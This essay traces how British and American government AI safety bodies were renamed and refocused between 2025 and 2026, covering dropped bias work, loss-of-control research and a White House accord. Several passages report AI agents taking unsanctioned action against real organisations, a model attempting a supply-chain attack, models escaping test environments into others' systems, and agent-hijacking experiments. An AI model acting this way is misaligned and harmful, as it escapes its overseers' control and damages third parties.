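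Meyer (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that there were signs Britain was "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. The prime minister's spokesman had already denied this, saying "This isn't about the US." Meyer's evidence is mostly timing and a similarity of tone, which doesn't settle whether Britain was following Trump.

### Did catastrophe's critics get what they wanted?

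The summit dismayed researchers who feared severe risks. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the summits' scientific report, said that world leaders needed to take major risks "much more seriously" and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for "greater focus and urgency" because the technology was moving so fast. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes both men, as well as Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, who defended the summit. She thought that "the right conversations are happening", even if the official results showed little progress. Her claim about conversations at the summit is harder to check than Bengio's complaint, which can be compared with the summit's statement.

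Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* quotes him and welcomes the end of that process, arguing that speculative risks had "always been a distraction" from urgent ones.

The Paris summit offers a rough test of that argument. If fear of catastrophe had kept governments from acting on bias, they should have found it easier to act once they stopped discussing catastrophe. Instead, they left bias out of their statement too. This is only one statement, and the drafters may have softened it hoping the United States would sign. Still, it suggests that reluctance to regulate did more than talk of extinction to keep governments from acting on present harms.

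The declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, put the subject under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and referred to "potential security aspects"; India's Ministry of External Affairs published the text. The United States signed this time, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration.

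### Kyle's announcement

Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also described many dangers. He said that criminals had used live deepfakes of bank officials to steal $25 million, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, but promised that its tests would not be a barrier to market access.

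The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would assess frontier AI alongside Ministry of Defence scientists. "AI security" now meant protecting the country from harm done with AI as well as protecting AI systems from attack.

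In the release, Kyle says the institute's work "won't change", but a few paragraphs earlier the release rules out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle explained this in Munich by saying that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, so it was not for them to decide what counted as bias.

### Had the institute's work changed?

A week before Bletchley, Sunak (2023) promised in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the institute would explore "all the risks", including bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) named four areas in which it would test new models before release: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, and safeguards. Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts.

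In the same document, the institute described two studies of bias. In one, researchers repeated an earlier experiment on stereotypes with newer image generators. The pictures had improved but showed the same stereotypes, and some requests for "a poor white person" still produced mostly people who did not look white.

In the other study, the researchers invented teenagers with various interests and had a language model, playing a friend, recommend careers to them. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model suggested diplomat in 93% of cases and historian in 4%. Once the researchers made the parents less affluent, the figures changed to 13% for diplomat and 74% for historian. The researchers chose career advice because it could affect people's later earnings.

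This study fits poorly with Kyle's distinction between scientists and politicians. Deciding whether such a difference is unjust is partly a political judgement, but the difference can be measured without making that judgement, as the institute had done. The institute had even presented demonstrations of societal impacts at Bletchley, where bias was off the agenda, though it warned that they were not robust research.

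The evidence from after February 2024 supports Kyle's account better. The institute had already said that its next studies of society would concentrate on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning effects on what people know and believe. Its first technical results, reported in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents, and safeguards. The AI Security Institute's blog has no post on bias from then until October 2026. The blog doesn't list every paper, and Meyer found that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce biases in transport or emergency services. But its last prominent work on bias came out while Sunak was still prime minister, a year before Kyle ruled the subject out.

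So Kyle roughly described what the institute's staff had been doing lately, but not what the government had set them up to do. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, went further in the press release, claiming that its focus "from the start has been on security". That fits most of the institute's testing but not the work of Summerfield's team. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) likewise told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

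Research on society continued under the new name, and Summerfield has become one of the AI Security Institute's research directors. The institute has since studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people, and why models tend to agree with whoever is using them. A pilot study on work, published in February 2026, measured productivity gains but not job losses. The institute now lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend), control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas, but does not mention bias.

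### Loss of control under the new name

Kyle set out the new division of labour most clearly in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) told her that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helped develop ways to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which was meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He then cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them.

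The press release does not mention loss of control. Meyer, who first published his article on 13 February, before Kyle's speech in Munich, concluded that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a reasonable inference from the release, but it was mistaken. Kyle said in the speech that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control".

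Together, his speech and letter cover weapons and cyber misuse, loss of control, and harmful content (deepfake fraud and images of child abuse). They leave bias to be handled elsewhere and do not treat job losses as a risk.

The institute's later work supports the letter. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant fund under its new name, which offered up to £200,000 for research on subjects including the "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can copy themselves. By February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen 60 projects.

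Later that year, during one of the AI Security Institute's own routine cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", the institute disclosed. In October it published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on). No foreign enemy or criminal gang had told the model to do this, so "security" is an odd word for protection against such behaviour, but the work continued under that name.

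### Who would deal with bias?

Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He wondered whether anyone still had a plan to address them.

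Birtwistle feared that the AI Security Institute would do only security work. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, did not mention bias but feared that it would do that work badly. She welcomed the prospect that the AI Security Institute might investigate military uses of AI, because hackers can exploit weaknesses in models and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. But she worried that "under the banner of security" it would give these systems "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic, on using AI in public services, in the same press release that renamed the institute.

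Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answered Birtwistle, since it named two programmes. Neither was an obvious replacement for the institute's ability to test the leading companies' models for bias before the public could use them.

The answer also depended on a department that the government broke up in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. It gave online safety and misinformation to the culture department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, regretted the loss of "a department that made sense" because it had brought related subjects together. The government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention bias in AI, the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance.

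## What did the United States change when it renamed its institute?

The Trump administration's objection to "AI safety" went further than Peter Kyle's. Kyle wanted the British institute to leave bias to others, while the administration thought officials had used safety as a pretext for censoring AI systems and regulating the companies that built them. This claim is about officials' motives and fits neither the broad nor the catastrophic meaning of safety, so someone could believe it and still want the government to test whether a chatbot helps people make nerve gas.

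### Safety as a cover for censorship

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (PPC Land, 2026). He called the order "harmful" and said that it "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on the development of AI, according to the trade publication Capacity. After the revocation, the largest developers no longer had to report their training plans and test results, but the US institute stayed open. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that Trump signed his own order later that week, Executive Order 14179, against "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI.

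In March, *WIRED* reported that NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, had sent new instructions to scientists who partner with the institute. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of them.

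Other second-hand accounts differ. Biometric Update reports that NIST told partners to remove every reference to the three terms from their objectives. Capacity reports that the instructions went to the institute's own staff, who were also told to help "expand America's global AI position". If Smith is right, a partner could keep studying fairness, though few scientists would miss the hint when NIST stopped asking for that work. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, saw a difficulty for NIST, which has long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

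The administration was partly right, because deciding what counts as misinformation involves political judgment, as Kyle had said of bias. But NIST removed "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", and "AI safety" also covers testing whether AI models can help with bioweapons. The administration wanted to keep those tests.

### Lutnick's statement

For a while it seemed the institute might not last. In February Fortune (2025) observed that gutting it would suit Trump's dislike of Biden's policies but not the stated views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had said at his confirmation hearing that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the center "Pro-Innovation,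 Pro-Science" in its headline and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

Lutnick began by complaining that for "far too long" people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". One would expect "safety" there instead of "national security", but perhaps he was thinking of the reporting duties in Biden's order, which rested on a law about national defence. Those duties did not tell companies what their models could say, and he gave no example of censorship.

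"Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he added. It is unclear what limits he meant. Trump had revoked Biden's order more than four months earlier, and the companies had worked with the institute voluntarily, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) article published by ABC News.

Lutnick then promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while making sure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Two sentences earlier he had called national security a pretext, and now he made it the centre's purpose. The two positions are consistent if Biden's officials abused a good reason, but Lutnick did not explain how to tell a genuine security standard from an abusive one.

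The rest of the statement lists six duties, some of which continued the work of the institute that Biden's officials had founded. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and write technical guidelines. In 2023 the White House had asked the institute to evaluate "dangerous capabilities" without saying which, whereas Lutnick said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute was already working on security, and by January 2025 it had published experiments on hijacking AI agents, in which attackers trick a system that acts on a user's behalf into following their instructions instead.

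The word "demonstrable" matters because a centre that waits for demonstrations may start late on risks that are hard to demonstrate. Testers can demonstrate a cyber risk by watching a model break into a practice network, but in June 2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that a model might escape its operators' control. The words "such as" left Lutnick's staff free to add to the list.

CAISI also had new duties, most of which concerned foreign countries. It would assess adversaries' AI systems, measure how widely people were adopting them, track international competition, and look for backdoors (hidden means of access) and "malign foreign influence". It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and work for American "dominance" of AI standards. Opposing another government's rules is not safety work in either meaning of the term,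 and it could conflict with safety work if those rules required companies to test their models.

The six duties leave out the guidance that the White House promised in 2023 on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and watermarking, though Lutnick did not announce that he was dropping anything. They also do not mention individual rights, which the American National Standards Institute included in its account of the 2024 strategy.

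Of the five kinds of harm, CAISI's remit still covers weapons and cyber misuse, plus false content if "malign foreign influence" includes propaganda. It does not include loss of control, although Kyle had kept that in Britain. CAISI was to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw the change as the institute's "core mission under a new name" and approved of the attention to model testing and security flaws. MacKenzie added that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term, which would make it as much a Republican project as a Democratic one.

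In an opinion article a month after the renaming, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote that the new name was "no accident" and described a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

They disagreed mainly about what the institute had been for. Carson was right if its core mission was to find out whether advanced models could help people carry out mass attacks, because that testing continued. But if it was also meant to protect people from discrimination and fake content, as Kamala Harris had wanted, it had lost half its mission, and Carson didn't mention that. He also had a practical reason to stress continuity, since he wanted Congress to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority".

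CAISI's later description of itself partly supports each of them. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was the spread of AI through the American economy, and others included support for American AI abroad and competition with China. Only two of the five, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, are about danger. Yet the same presentation describes tests of "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains" and agreements that let staff examine companies' models before release. Carvao was right that priorities had changed, but "above all" was too strong because the centre still did this work.

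### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers applied the censorship argument more directly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. They recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. As of March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

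The advisers also wanted the federal government to buy only AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas", according to the plan's text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump signed an order to that effect the same day. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order bars agencies from contracts for chatbots that show partisan bias, which it defines to include diversity, equity and inclusion and critical race theory. The order calls such ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that Harris had earlier applied to the ruin of one person's life.

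A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied that these measures themselves looked like "top-down censorship" and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The administration can answer that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys. That is a reasonable defence of the purchasing rule, since companies can still sell other chatbots to everyone else, but a weaker defence of editing the framework, which NIST writes for the whole country.

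The plan covers other dangers more broadly than Lutnick's statement does. According to CSET's summary, CAISI would test American models for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. Federal agencies would monitor AI's effect on jobs, and courts would get help dealing with fabricated evidence. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would run a programme to make AI easier to understand and control, because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan therefore touches on four of the five kinds of harm, leaving out bias in the sense of discrimination.

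### "Safety" disappears from other names

The international network of government AI testing bodies later dropped "safety" from its name too. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", with joint research, testing and guidance to reduce harm from advanced AI. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

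The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI's development. Neither reason explains why "safety" was dropped, since faster development does not obviously make AI safer. It seems more likely that members wanted a name that the American and British bodies could share, as both had already dropped the word, though the announcement does not mention this. Officials now spoke of trust, which they called vital for persuading people to adopt AI. Emmanuel Macron had justified regulation in much the same way in Paris.

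American politicians were also adopting the British word, "security". On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", under which companies may let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead. The new arrangement only loosely resembles Biden's, which Trump had revoked, though PPC Land called the two close. Biden had required companies to report their own test results, whereas Trump invited them to submit their models for review.

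Two weeks later, staff of the House of Representatives drafted a bill to give the centre a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it $20 million a year, but no power to regulate. The centre would evaluate threats to national and economic security, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its director could decide whether to publish the results. The word "safety" does not appear in the draft. "Security" seems to have been a late choice for the name, because an entry for the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". By November, the bill had not changed the centre's name or funding.

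Trump had disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, and on 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea through a poll on Trump's social network and a speech at the United Nations. Trump applied the term to all AI and meant it as praise. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and those who fear losing control of AI have long used it as a warning.

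By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, with innovation now ahead of standards. Its duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six points, replacing "AI" with "SI" and the name of a particular laboratory with "NIST staff". The "demonstrable risks" are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That month CAISSI also helped write guidance on AI agents that act outside their users' instructions. The NSA (2026), an American intelligence agency, announced the guidance.

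### Did the White House accord bring "safety" back?

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed an agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Although that title leaves out the word "safety", the signatories agreed that every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely" and spoke of "a safe future for everyone". News reports also describe a promise to meet regularly about safety standards.

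The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant to address "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which nearly matches Lutnick's list. But the companies must also monitor "alignment" and ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump had now signed a document that covered loss of control, which Lutnick had left out. None of the four layers deals with bias, harm to work or false content.

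By then, incidents at the companies themselves had demonstrated the risk. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense" to turn the measures into law one day, but the accord does not yet impose any legal duty. This helps to explain why the administration could tolerate talk of safety again. It had objected that safety was a pretext for regulation and censorship, and the accord involved neither. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser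 David Sacks congratulated the companies on "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start".

### The centre in late 2026

The accord gives CAISI no part in these checks, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The centre was poorly equipped to do so. AP found that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money. A new director had lost the job within days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

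Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to that report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help run the centre.

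Critics told AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. If the centre were still publishing reports, outsiders could test these predictions by comparing those from before and after the move.
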